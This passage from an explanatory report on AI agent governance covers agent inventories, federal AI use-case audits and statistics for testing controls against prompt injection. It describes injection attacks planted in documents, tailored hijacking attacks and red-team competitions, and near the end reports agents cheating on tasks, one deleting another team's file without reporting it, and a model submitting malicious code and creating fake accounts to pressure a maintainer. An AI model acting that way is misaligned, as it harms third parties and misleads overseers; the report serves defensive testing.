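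4. *Responsive.* The checker sends an unannounced message through the normal channel, and the owner or a named deputy replies within one working day.

Forty of the 50 listed owners pass all four checks. Of the other ten, three had left the company, four did not know they owned the agent, two could not stop it and one never replied. If the insurer had only compared names with staff records, it would have reported a pass rate of 94%.

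The failures need different fixes. The insurer can catch leavers automatically by linking the inventory to staff records and blocking each departure from being completed until someone else accepts the leaver's agents. For the four who did not know, somebody seems to have filled in the field from an organisation chart. Requiring people to accept ownership before it starts would prevent that.

The ownership figure now looks quite different from the one on the original slide:

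| What the insurer counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a named owner | 388 ÷ 400 | 97% |
| All estimated agents with a named owner | 388 ÷ 500 | 78% |
| All estimated agents with a real owner | 388 × 0.8 ÷ 500 | about 62% |

The last figure is less exact than it looks. With 40 passes out of 50, the true pass rate among the 388 could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. That alone puts ownership coverage between 52% and 69%, and uncertainty about the total of 500 extends the range to just over 70%. A figure of 66% next quarter would therefore not show an improvement.

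The calculation also assumes that none of the 100 unregistered agents has an owner. No owner is on record for them, but somebody built each one and may well be looking after it. The insurer can test the assumption on the 30 it has found. If 12 of those have an owner who passes the checks, and the same proportion holds for the other 70, ownership coverage rises to about 70%. That estimate would probably still be too high, since agents that a search can find are probably better looked after than those it can't.

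Orphan agents are agents that are still running without an active owner. The insurer has about 90 in its inventory. These are the 12 with no named owner and, based on the sample, about 78 whose named owner would fail a check. If the unregistered agents have no owners either, the total is about 190.

Orphan agents accumulate because an agent keeps its credentials and its schedule after its project ends. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey have a formal process for decommissioning agents, according to BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds*. One remedy is to give every agent's credentials an expiry date and let only a current owner renew them. An orphan agent then loses its access even if nobody has noticed it. Some orphan agents do important work, so the company needs to send warnings well before their credentials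 expire.

### What companies report about themselves

Much of the published evidence on how well companies know their agents comes from surveys of security staff. Three from 2026 bear on inventories:

| Survey | Respondents | Answers | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives, six countries | 47% confident they can identify all their agents | Okta, which sells identity software, including for agents |
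| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | 68% highly confident in their visibility; 82% discovered unknown agents in the past year | Token Security, a security company |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2,800 security executives and practitioners, 10 countries | 99% found ungoverned AI in the past year | Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products |

All three sponsors have something to gain if the problem looks serious. But security chiefs have a reason to overstate how well they control it, so the bias may go in both directions.

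In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), respondents rated statements such as "I know where my agents are" on a scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree. Of these respondents, 47% felt confident that they could identify every agent, and fewer than 30% strongly agreed. Nobody measured the share of agents that companies can identify.

Confidence may not match ability very closely. German respondents were the most confident in their oversight of agents, yet 58% of them placed their organisation in the lower two of four maturity levels. This is weak evidence because only about 26 respondents, 8.5% of the sample, were German.

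The Cloud Security Alliance figures are better evidence on this point. In its survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility and 82% had discovered agents they did not know about, so at least half must have been in both groups. 41% of respondents had discovered unknown agents more than once. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, the survey ran online in January 2026.

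The headline on that article, like others about the survey, overstates the answers. Respondents said they had *discovered* previously unknown agents, so those agents are no longer unknown. A company that searches every week will find more of them than one that never looks, so some of the 82% may be the better-run companies. The survey shows that inventories were incomplete at some point in the year, but not how many agents were missing.

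The 99% figure in the Palo Alto Networks survey has a similar problem, and its definition is looser, since "ungoverned AI" could include an employee pasting text into a free chatbot. Because nearly every respondent gave the same answer, the question can't distinguish good inventories from bad ones.

### The US government's inventories

Federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a December 2020 executive order, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. They count "use cases", meaning specific scenarios in which an agency uses AI. Many of these are not agents, but the counting problems are the same, and auditors have published their findings on these lists.

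The latest published cycle covers 2025. OMB released the combined inventory on 14 April 2026 with 3,611 use cases, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Much of the remainder had not started. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that about 9% of all entries had already ended but were still listed because agencies must include a retired use for one more year. The total is therefore about twice the number of AI systems at work in the government.

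The growth rate for federal AI use cases depends on which 2024 total is used. Global Government Forum puts it at 105%, from 1,757 use cases in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. The higher rate uses an incomplete 2024 list, because several agencies had missed that year's deadline. The updated 2024 list has 2,133 use cases, as FedScoop reported.

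The lower rate is also inflated. NASA's count rose from 18 use cases to 425 after it started to include research and development projects, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the rise didn't reflect a major change in actual use. That reporting change accounts for more than a quarter of the government's growth.

A percentage can fall even when the count behind it rises. Brookings found that agencies flagged 351 use cases as posing risks to rights or safety in 2024 and 445 as high-impact, a more narrowly defined category, in 2025. The share fell from 16.5% to 12.3% because the whole inventory grew faster.

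The combined inventory deliberately leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. The Defense Department had reported 378 use cases internally as of February 2026, according to GAO's October report on the department, *Artificial Intelligence*. These exclusions do little harm if readers know about them, but the omissions that auditors had to uncover are more worrying.

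GAO's audit of the IRS is the most detailed. The IRS had 126 active use cases in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO found 62 entries with at least one quality problem. More than a quarter of the use cases did not state an expected benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or a life-cycle stage, so a reader could not tell whether the AI was running. (Dividing 62 by 126 would be a mistake, because GAO included inactive entries when it looked for missing statuses.)

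GAO also found that the inventory omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and several contracted tools that helped criminal investigators gather information online. The officials responsible knew that the IRS had a process for governing AI but not that it applied to contracted tools. Investigators also worried about revealing sensitive methods. For sensitive uses, GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed list. The same arrangement would work for a company's fraud or legal team.

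Staff cuts made all this worse. The team that governs AI at the IRS lost more than three-quarters of its people and suspended its quality reviews in early 2025. It then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it considered a partial entry better than none. That was sensible given the cuts, since the contact can supply the rest later. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, but GAO's website lists them all as open.

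The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024 and produced its first in March 2026, with seven use cases, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that in September the agency's inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses.

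GAO audited US federal agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found that only 5 of 20 agencies had provided comprehensive information about each use they reported. Two of the other agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. A legal duty to keep an inventory evidently doesn't make it complete, so a company with only an internal policy has little reason to expect better.

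### Why an incomplete list is still worth having

An inventory doesn't stop attacks, and an agent can leak customer files even if its owner passes all four checks. It is unclear whether ownership predicts fewer incidents. Among the security chiefs in Okta's survey who were fully confident they knew where their agents were, roughly 80% were still highly concerned about excessive access.

Counting matters because people apply and test the other controls by working through a list. In April 2026 federal agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to certain high-impact uses of AI or stop using them. An official enforcing that deadline from the inventory could not have acted on a tool that wasn't in it. Errors in the entries also cause problems. In late 2024 the IRS was using deployment dates in its inventory to schedule reviews of its AI, and some of the dates were wrong. It might have missed an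 OMB deadline if GAO's auditors had not pointed this out.

If an agent starts sending odd payments at night, the person on duty needs to know who owns it and which credentials to revoke. An entry that lists only the agent's name, owner and credentials is enough.

Testers also need the list to choose which agents to test. When the insurer tests its gateway, it can now draw its sample from the 430 agents it can name. It should test all 30 newly found agents, since nobody has yet checked what they can reach.

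## Testing whether a control stops an attack

In June the insurer tests whether the controls on its claims agents keep customer files inside the company. (All the insurer's figures in this section are invented.) Before running any attacks, the team writes down the harm it is testing for and decides what counts as a successful attack. The harm is a customer file reaching an account that the insurer doesn't control. An attack succeeds if a fake customer file, made for the test, arrives in an outside account that the testers own.

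That criterion ignores what the agent says it did. An agent might say it sent a file when the transfer failed, or send a file and report only routine work. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), warns against letting the system under test grade itself and recommends scoring from evidence such as outbound network records and changes to files.

The team runs 200 attacks, each a prompt injection in a claim document, and 500 ordinary actions. It resets the agents and their files between runs so that one attack can't influence the next. For every attack it records how far the attack got:

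| Stage | Attacks that got this far |
|---|---|
| Testers plant the instruction | 200 |
| The filter on incoming documents lets it through | 80 |
| The agent attempts the transfer | 20 |
| The file arrives outside | 4 |

attack success rate = attacks that achieve the attacker's aim ÷ attacks attempted = 4 ÷ 200 = 2%

The middle rows show what to repair. The gateway refused 16 of the 20 transfers that agents attempted, and the four it allowed all went to the approved file-storage service, through the same gap as in May. The headline rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing the same four files by the 80 attacks that passed the filter gives 5%, while dividing them by the 20 attempted transfers gives 20%, so the insurer has to print the denominator next to the rate.

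### Counting attacks, tasks and actions

Attack success rate covers only what an attacker wanted. An agent can break a rule with no attacker involved, as the invoice agent did when it renewed a subscription. Dehghantanha defines two broader measures:

unsafe action rate = test tasks with at least one policy violation ÷ all test tasks

policy adherence rate = executed actions that comply with policy ÷ all executed actions

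Suppose the insurer runs 200 tasks, some ordinary and some with an attack in them, and the agents take 25 actions in each. In 40 of the tasks, one action breaks a policy. The policy adherence rate is 4,960 of 5,000 actions, or 99.2%. The unsafe action rate is 40 of 200 tasks, or 20%. A board that heard only the first figure would probably underestimate how many tasks included an unsafe action.

The adherence rate also improves when agents do more harmless work. If each agent looked up ten more records per task, the rate would rise to 99.4% with the same 40 violations. The task-level rate is better to report for harms such as a leaked database, where one violation is enough. But in that rate, a task with one trivial violation counts the same as a task with ten serious ones.

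Testers also have to decide how to score partly completed attacks. Suppose an injected instruction tells an agent to email out some files, delete the originals and send a ransom note, and the agent stops after the email. If testers count an attack as successful only when the agent completes every step, they will record this as a successful defence, even though the files have been leaked. Dehghantanha counts partial outcomes as failures of the system by default, which seems right for anything involving data.

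### The model, the filter and the limit

Three things kept the insurer's rate down to 2%. The filter, separate software that inspects text on its way to the agent, blocked some instructions, and the model ignored others. The gateway, a limit outside the model, blocked most of the transfers that agents attempted. A good result for any one of them is little evidence that the other two work.

Published tests show how much attack results can differ between a model alone and the same model with filters. Anthropic ran attacks on several Claude models with and without filters for the July 2026 system card of Claude Opus 5. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. In the coding tests, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The browser tests used attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their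 weaknesses, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

| Model and setting | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5, coding | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.41%; 11 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
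| Claude Mythos 5, browser | 29.7%; 71 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Without filters, Opus 5 is the clear choice for browsing, and Mythos 5 might be slightly preferable for coding. With filters on, the two tie in the browser and Opus 5 does better in coding. The rise from 8 to 11 scenarios for Mythos 5 is probably chance. The coding filters only inspected what tools returned to the model, while the browser also had a second filter that could block dangerous actions.

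The zeros are good evidence that these two browser filters together work against those attacks. Measuring the pair is also safer than multiplying two separate failure rates, because the filters may not fail independently. Anthropic argues that they do, since one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions, but an instruction worded like an ordinary business request might get past both.

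"The model refused" can mean that it turned down a malicious user's request or that it ignored an instruction somebody planted in a document (prompt injection). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, yet matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. A supplier's refusal rate therefore doesn't show how well a model resists prompt injection.

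These figures don't measure whether the insurer's gateway works. The team can test it without the model by having a script attempt transfers to approved destinations, unapproved destinations, and a stranger's account at an approved service. Because the gateway is conventional software, a few dozen well-chosen cases can test much of its behavior. Testing a payment limit requires payments just below, at and just above the threshold, and a series of small payments that together exceed it. These tests would not cover an agent copying a customer's details into a letter it had permission to post.

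### Old attacks and new ones

The choice of attacks can change a test result more than the choice of model. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) contains the best-known demonstration. "Agent hijacking" is NIST's term for prompt injection.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent then encounters data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

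The strongest of the framework's published attacks succeeded against this version of the model 11% of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for that version, using a random subset of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The testers held tasks back when they wrote the new attacks, so the jump can't be due to attacks that worked only on the tasks they were written for. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments. Both measurements used the same model, so the 11% was low mostly because the attacks were old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and neither figure is a guide to current models, but a company that only replays a published list of attacks can still underestimate how often attacks would succeed.

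NIST also separated the results by harm. The average success rate was 57% across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to downloading and running a malicious program. Running the program was among the more successful tasks and is far more serious than sending the email, because the program can enable further attacks. The average would be the same if these two tasks swapped success rates, so the insurer should report leaks of customer data separately from stray emails.

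Tests also need checking. If a bug makes a malicious task impossible to complete, the scenario will count as a successful defence every time. NIST staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, including fixing bugs in its default scenarios.

### Results from 2026

Public competitions are one way to get new attacks. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Attackers succeeded against every model at least once. Gray Swan, which organised the competition, reported 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. An attack counted as a success only if it also hid the agent's action from the user.

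The models varied widely in how well they resisted attacks. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, despite being one of the most capable models at the time. Gray Swan found that a model's family predicted its resistance much better than its general ability did, so a company can't assume that the most capable model is the most secure.

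Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks that people submitted to its competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked against several models:

| Model | One attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
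| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest rival | not given | not given | 9.2% |

Attacks succeeded against most other developers' models between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their filters against prompt injection, while the other models may have had theirs, so the known difference in conditions favours the other models, if anything.

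The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 combines average rates of 4.1% for agents that operate a computer screen, 0.3% for coding agents and 0.0% for agents that only call tools, so an insurer whose agents click through old claims software should use 4.1%. Anthropic also left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because models usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but the figures therefore cover only attacks developed against other models.

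Results like these go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on 9 November, and customers who have switched now run a model that the September tests did not cover. Dehghantanha recommends rerunning security tests whenever models, prompts or policies change, and suggests rejecting any change that raises the unsafe action rate by more than two percentage points. That rule would let an agent's rate rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, five times the original, so a company with low rates needs a stricter limit.

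Results from different developers are even harder to compare. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's own tests in August gave average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, three versions of an older model. The order was reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Anthropic reported in July that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Both sets of results could be right, because the attacks and dates differed and OpenAI's three figures are close together. But a buyer who saw only one set could easily pick the wrong version.

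Developers don't use the same units. VentureBeat found some reporting attack success rates, one giving a robustness score on which higher is better, and one claiming improvement without any number. The robustness score fell from 0.998 to 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, that small drop means failures rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

### When the attacker tries again

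An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the insurer's 2% attack success rate, the chance that 50 attacks in a row fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. With 200 attacks, that chance rises to 98%. The same arithmetic explains the gap between action-level and task-level rates, because an agent that takes 25 actions in a task has 25 chances to break a rule.

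If attempts are independent, one failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Real attempts share a model, a filter and often their wording, so they tend to fail or succeed together. At the insurer, 40 of the 200 test attacks aimed at the file-storage service, and all four successes were among them, a success rate of 10% for those attacks and zero for the other 160. An attacker who knows to target the storage service would have about a 99.5% chance of getting through at least once in 50 tries, while one who keeps aiming at unapproved websites would probably fail all 50 times. The 64% is right only for an attacker who picks a new attack at random each time.

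Published results show the same clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on that older model had a success rate of 4.7% for one attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. When NIST repeated its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%.

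Anthropic's July tests of agents that operate a computer screen show an extreme case of clustering. About 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. If successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. The pooled rate is a poor description of both the weak scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, and the other 13, where none did.

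When some scenarios are easier to attack than others, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the average chance of a breach. But the formula can also understate that chance if an attacker learns from each refusal. Testers should therefore measure repeated attempts directly and report how many scenarios were breached at least once.

The formula is still useful for deciding how many attempts to allow. If the insurer suspended an agent after three suspicious documents, an attacker with a 2% chance per attempt would have about a 6% chance of success before the suspension, assuming the filter flags every attempt. Checking that assumption requires a separate test of detection.

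### Whether test attacks resemble real ones

Anthropic says its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agents, and every extra attempt increases the risk that someone notices. On this view, the published attack success rates are higher than real attackers would achieve.

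Both points are weaker than they look. NIST's new attacks worked in three environments they weren't designed for, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target. An attacker can also make many attempts without targeting anyone twice. Anthropic notes in its September card that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent it fools.

Tests can also be too easy. In the July coding tests, Anthropic attacked Opus 5 with an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models. In the competition data, NIST found that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Attacks developed on older and probably weaker models should therefore do badly against Opus 5, so the 0.56% may understate how well an attacker could do by working on Opus 5 directly. Models may also behave differently if they notice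 they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has not adequately measured this effect.

An attack success rate is therefore a poor forecast of breaches. Gray Swan argues that even a 0.5% rate is serious because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but that rate applies only to attacks, and nearly all of those inputs are ordinary invoices and emails. To forecast breaches, the insurer would need to know how many attacks it faces and how good they are, and it probably doesn't.

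Realism matters less when a test is meant to find faults. The four files that reached the testers' account show that the gateway has one, and the insurer should fix it whether or not a criminal would have found it.

### The cost of blocking legitimate work

A gateway that refused every transfer would have an attack success rate of zero, and the claims department would have to stop work. That is why the insurer's team also ran 500 ordinary actions. The controls blocked 15 of them:

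wrongful block rate = legitimate actions blocked ÷ legitimate actions attempted = 15 ÷ 500 = 3%

If the test actions resemble the 10,000 consequential actions that the agents carry out each month, the controls will wrongly block about 300 a month. At ten minutes each, those blocks will take up 50 hours of staff time. If only five real attacks occur in the same month, nearly every block will be a mistake. Staff will start asking for exemptions, and if the control annoys them enough, it may be switched off.

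Developers publish less about wrongful blocks, and their figures are easy to misread. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger, so it isn't the rate of wrongful blocks. The safeguards also mostly target misuse in fields such as hacking and biology, and they send the requests they catch to an older model instead of refusing them.

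Rerouting may give a customer who pays for a newer model an older model's work, which a count of refusals would miss, so the logs should record which model acted. In Gray Swan's tests of Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over in about half of the coding runs. Attacks succeeded about equally rarely with either model, once in 1,653 runs with the older one and four times in 5,471 with the newer one.

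A model that refuses more malicious requests may also refuse more honest users. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious coding requests and 61 legitimate ones, ten times each. Many of the legitimate requests looked suspicious. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones, while Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. A bank might reasonably prefer Mythos 5.1, and a team of security testers might reasonably prefer Opus 5.

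The insurer faces the same trade-off when it repairs the gateway. It changes the gateway to check the storage account as well as the name of the storage service, then reruns the 200 attacks along with 100 new ones from testers who know about the change. This time no file arrives outside the company. Wrongful blocks rise from 15 to 25 in 500, mostly because agents send repair instructions to garages' own storage accounts, which nobody had put on the approved list.

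## What a test without failures proves

After the insurer repaired its gateway, the team ran 300 attacks and no file got out. (All the insurer's figures in this section are invented.) The head of claims tells the board that the team tested the gateway and nothing failed, so it works. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The team ran enough trials.
2. The trials were a fair sample of what the gateway will face.
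3. Nothing relevant has changed since the test.
4. The agents behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

The team can use arithmetic to check only one premise, that it ran enough trials. The other premises depend on how the team chose its attacks, what engineers have changed since the test, and how the model responds to being tested.

### Enough trials

The insurer's payment limit is a simpler case than the gateway. When an agent attempts a payment above a threshold without a manager's approval, the payment system should refuse it. Each such attempt is one trial, and it counts as a failure if the payment goes through.

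Suppose the limit fails with probability p each time. As with repeated attacks, the chance that n independent trials in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The tester therefore looks for the failure rate at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is a ceiling on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

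| Clean trials | Ceiling on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 60% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The ceiling is the highest failure rate the trials can't rule out, and the actual rate may be much lower. A limit that passes all 25 trials may never fail, but the trials can't rule out that it fails one time in nine. The last column is 0.98^n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials if the limit really fails 2% of the time. At that rate, a team that runs 25 trials will more often than not see no failures, and it would need 149 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

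A 1% failure rate can still mean many failures, so the insurer should multiply the ceiling by the number of times the control has to act. If all 10,000 of the agents' monthly consequential actions relied on a control that failed 1% of the time, it would fail 100 times a month. Lowering the ceiling to one failure a month would take about 30,000 clean trials. The payment limit has far fewer chances to fail, because it only matters when an agent tries to exceed it. If agents do that 50 times a month, a 1% failure rate means one bad payment every two months on average.

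Retesting after a failure can make a control look more reliable than it is. If a team runs 25 trials and, whenever any fail, runs another 25 and reports only the second batch, a control with a 2% failure rate will get a clean report 84% of the time. The failure has to stay in the count unless someone has found and fixed its cause, in which case the count restarts from zero. One failure in 60 trials raises the ceiling on the failure rate from 4.9% to 7.7%.

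The formula also holds only if testers notice every failure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its counts of cheating by AI models as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor detects only half of the failures, the ceiling roughly doubles.

### Where auditors' small samples come from

Auditors often accept samples this small. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of six large accounting firms. When the firms test a control by sampling, they typically plan for zero deviations, and most want 90% to 95% confidence that the control deviates no more than 5% to 10% of the time. Those choices give samples of between 22 and 59 items. The sizes come from the same formula, rearranged:

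n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable failure rate)

To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a tolerable rate of 10%, a test needs 22 items with no failures. At 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, it needs 59. One firm reported going as low as 60% confidence, at which nine items with no failures would be enough for a tolerable rate of 10%.

The samples are small because auditors can accept a fairly high failure rate. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, an auditor who relies mainly on the sample might tolerate a rate of 5% or less, and one who also has other evidence might tolerate 10% or less. Under the same standard, a control failure doesn't always produce an error in the accounts, because a payment with no sign of the required approval may still be proper.

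That reasoning does not apply well to the insurer's payment limit. When the limit fails, an unauthorised payment leaves the company, and an attacker who discovers the fault can use it again. If the insurer tests 25 payments because auditors do, it also adopts, without deciding to, a tolerance of roughly one failure in ten.

### When one test is enough

Christensen and colleagues found that the accounting firms sample less often when a control is automated. This makes sense because a clerk's care in checking invoices may vary from day to day, so the auditor learns something from each extra invoice. A program that always treats the same input the same way will refuse the twenty-fifth identical payment if it refused the first. One test is therefore enough for that kind of payment, and the 11% ceiling is much too high.

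But repeating that payment gives no information about other kinds, so with fixed code the choice of cases matters more than the number of trials. Suppose the payment system compares amounts without converting currencies, and some foreign payments fall below the threshold as a result. If these make up 2% of the payments the system should refuse, a random sample of 25 payments it should refuse has a 60% chance of including none of them. A tester who lists the kinds of payment and tries one of each would find the fault on the first foreign payment.

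A control therefore qualifies for this treatment if the same input always gives the same result, if a tester can list the kinds of input, and if nobody can change it without leaving a record. Few of the controls on an agent meet all these conditions:

| Control | Does it always behave alike? | What a convincing clean test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the payment system | Yes, until someone changes the code or the threshold | One trial of each kind of payment |
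| Gateway's list of destinations | Yes, for a given list and setting | One trial of each route and kind of destination, plus a record of changes |
| Model-based filter for prompt injection | Perhaps on identical text, but not reliably on reworded text | Many different attacks |
| Agent's own decision to ask for approval | No | Many scenarios, with several runs of each |

A fixed payment limit depends on the agent's judgement if the agent supplies a fact that the limit relies on. For example, if refunds are exempt from the limit and the agent decides which payments to label as refunds, the code is still predictable, but it won't stop a bad payment that the agent labels as a refund.

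### A fair sample

Under *AS 2315*, an auditor who samples an account balance should give every item a chance of selection, and can't find missing items by sampling the recorded ones. Likewise, trials on registered agents give the insurer no information about unregistered ones. Picking items by eye, known as haphazard selection, is also risky, because there is some evidence that auditors struggle to choose without bias. Five of the firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues allow it, and only one of them said it requires a larger sample.

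Attacks are harder to sample than payments because there is no list of future attacks to draw from. If the insurer's team hadn't thought of the file-storage service in its first round of testing, it would have reported 160 attacks without a success, and the formula would have given a ceiling of 1.9%. That ceiling would have been correct for the kinds of attack the team tried, but it would not have applied to attacks through the storage service.

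The 300 clean attacks after the repair have a milder form of the same problem. The engineers had seen the results of the 200 old attacks when they changed the gateway, so rerunning those attacks mainly confirms that the known gap is closed. The 100 new attacks, which came from testers who knew about the change, are better evidence. Counting only those 100, the ceiling is 3% rather than the 1% calculated from all 300.

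### Repeating one scenario

A team can reach 300 trials cheaply by running 30 scenarios ten times each. This gives much less information than 300 different scenarios, because an agent that resists a particular forged invoice once will probably resist it again. Statisticians describe the similarity between repeats with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the repeats are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result. With m runs of each scenario:

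effective number of trials ≈ n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between repeats is 0, the insurer's 300 runs count as 300 independent trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate is 1%. At a correlation of 0.5, the runs count as about 55 trials, and the ceiling is about 5%. If repeats always agree, the runs count as only 30 trials, and the ceiling is 9.5%.

When every run gives the same result, the team can't measure whether runs within a scenario resemble each other more than runs from different scenarios. Unless it has seen enough failures in earlier tests to estimate this correlation, the team should count scenarios rather than runs. Repeats are still worth running because an agent may resist an attack nine times and give in on the tenth.

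Copies of an agent raise the same issue. If 25 agents share a model and a prompt, testing each one once is more like testing one system 25 times than testing 25 different systems.

### When the system changes

A test that finds no failures with one model may find some with another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how widely models differ. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case from this test, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

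The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The last column below, calculated from those scores, gives the chance that a model would not cheat in any of 25 runs if the tester drew a scenario at random for each run.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of 25 clean runs |
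|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | practically zero |

Gemini 3.8 Flash would almost certainly fail at least once in 25 runs, but 25 runs without a failure would be weak grounds for preferring Astra to Opus 5.5. The scores are also uncertain. Faisal gives Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which stretches nearly from Astra's score to Neon's. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

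Two Gemini 4 models differ here by a factor of more than two, so a company can't assume that a clean result for one model applies to others in the same product line. A clean result for one harm also doesn't carry over to another. Google's newest models were among the strongest in the tracker's prompt-injection test, where OpenAI and Anthropic no longer held all the top places.

Changing the text a model works from can matter as much as changing the model. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

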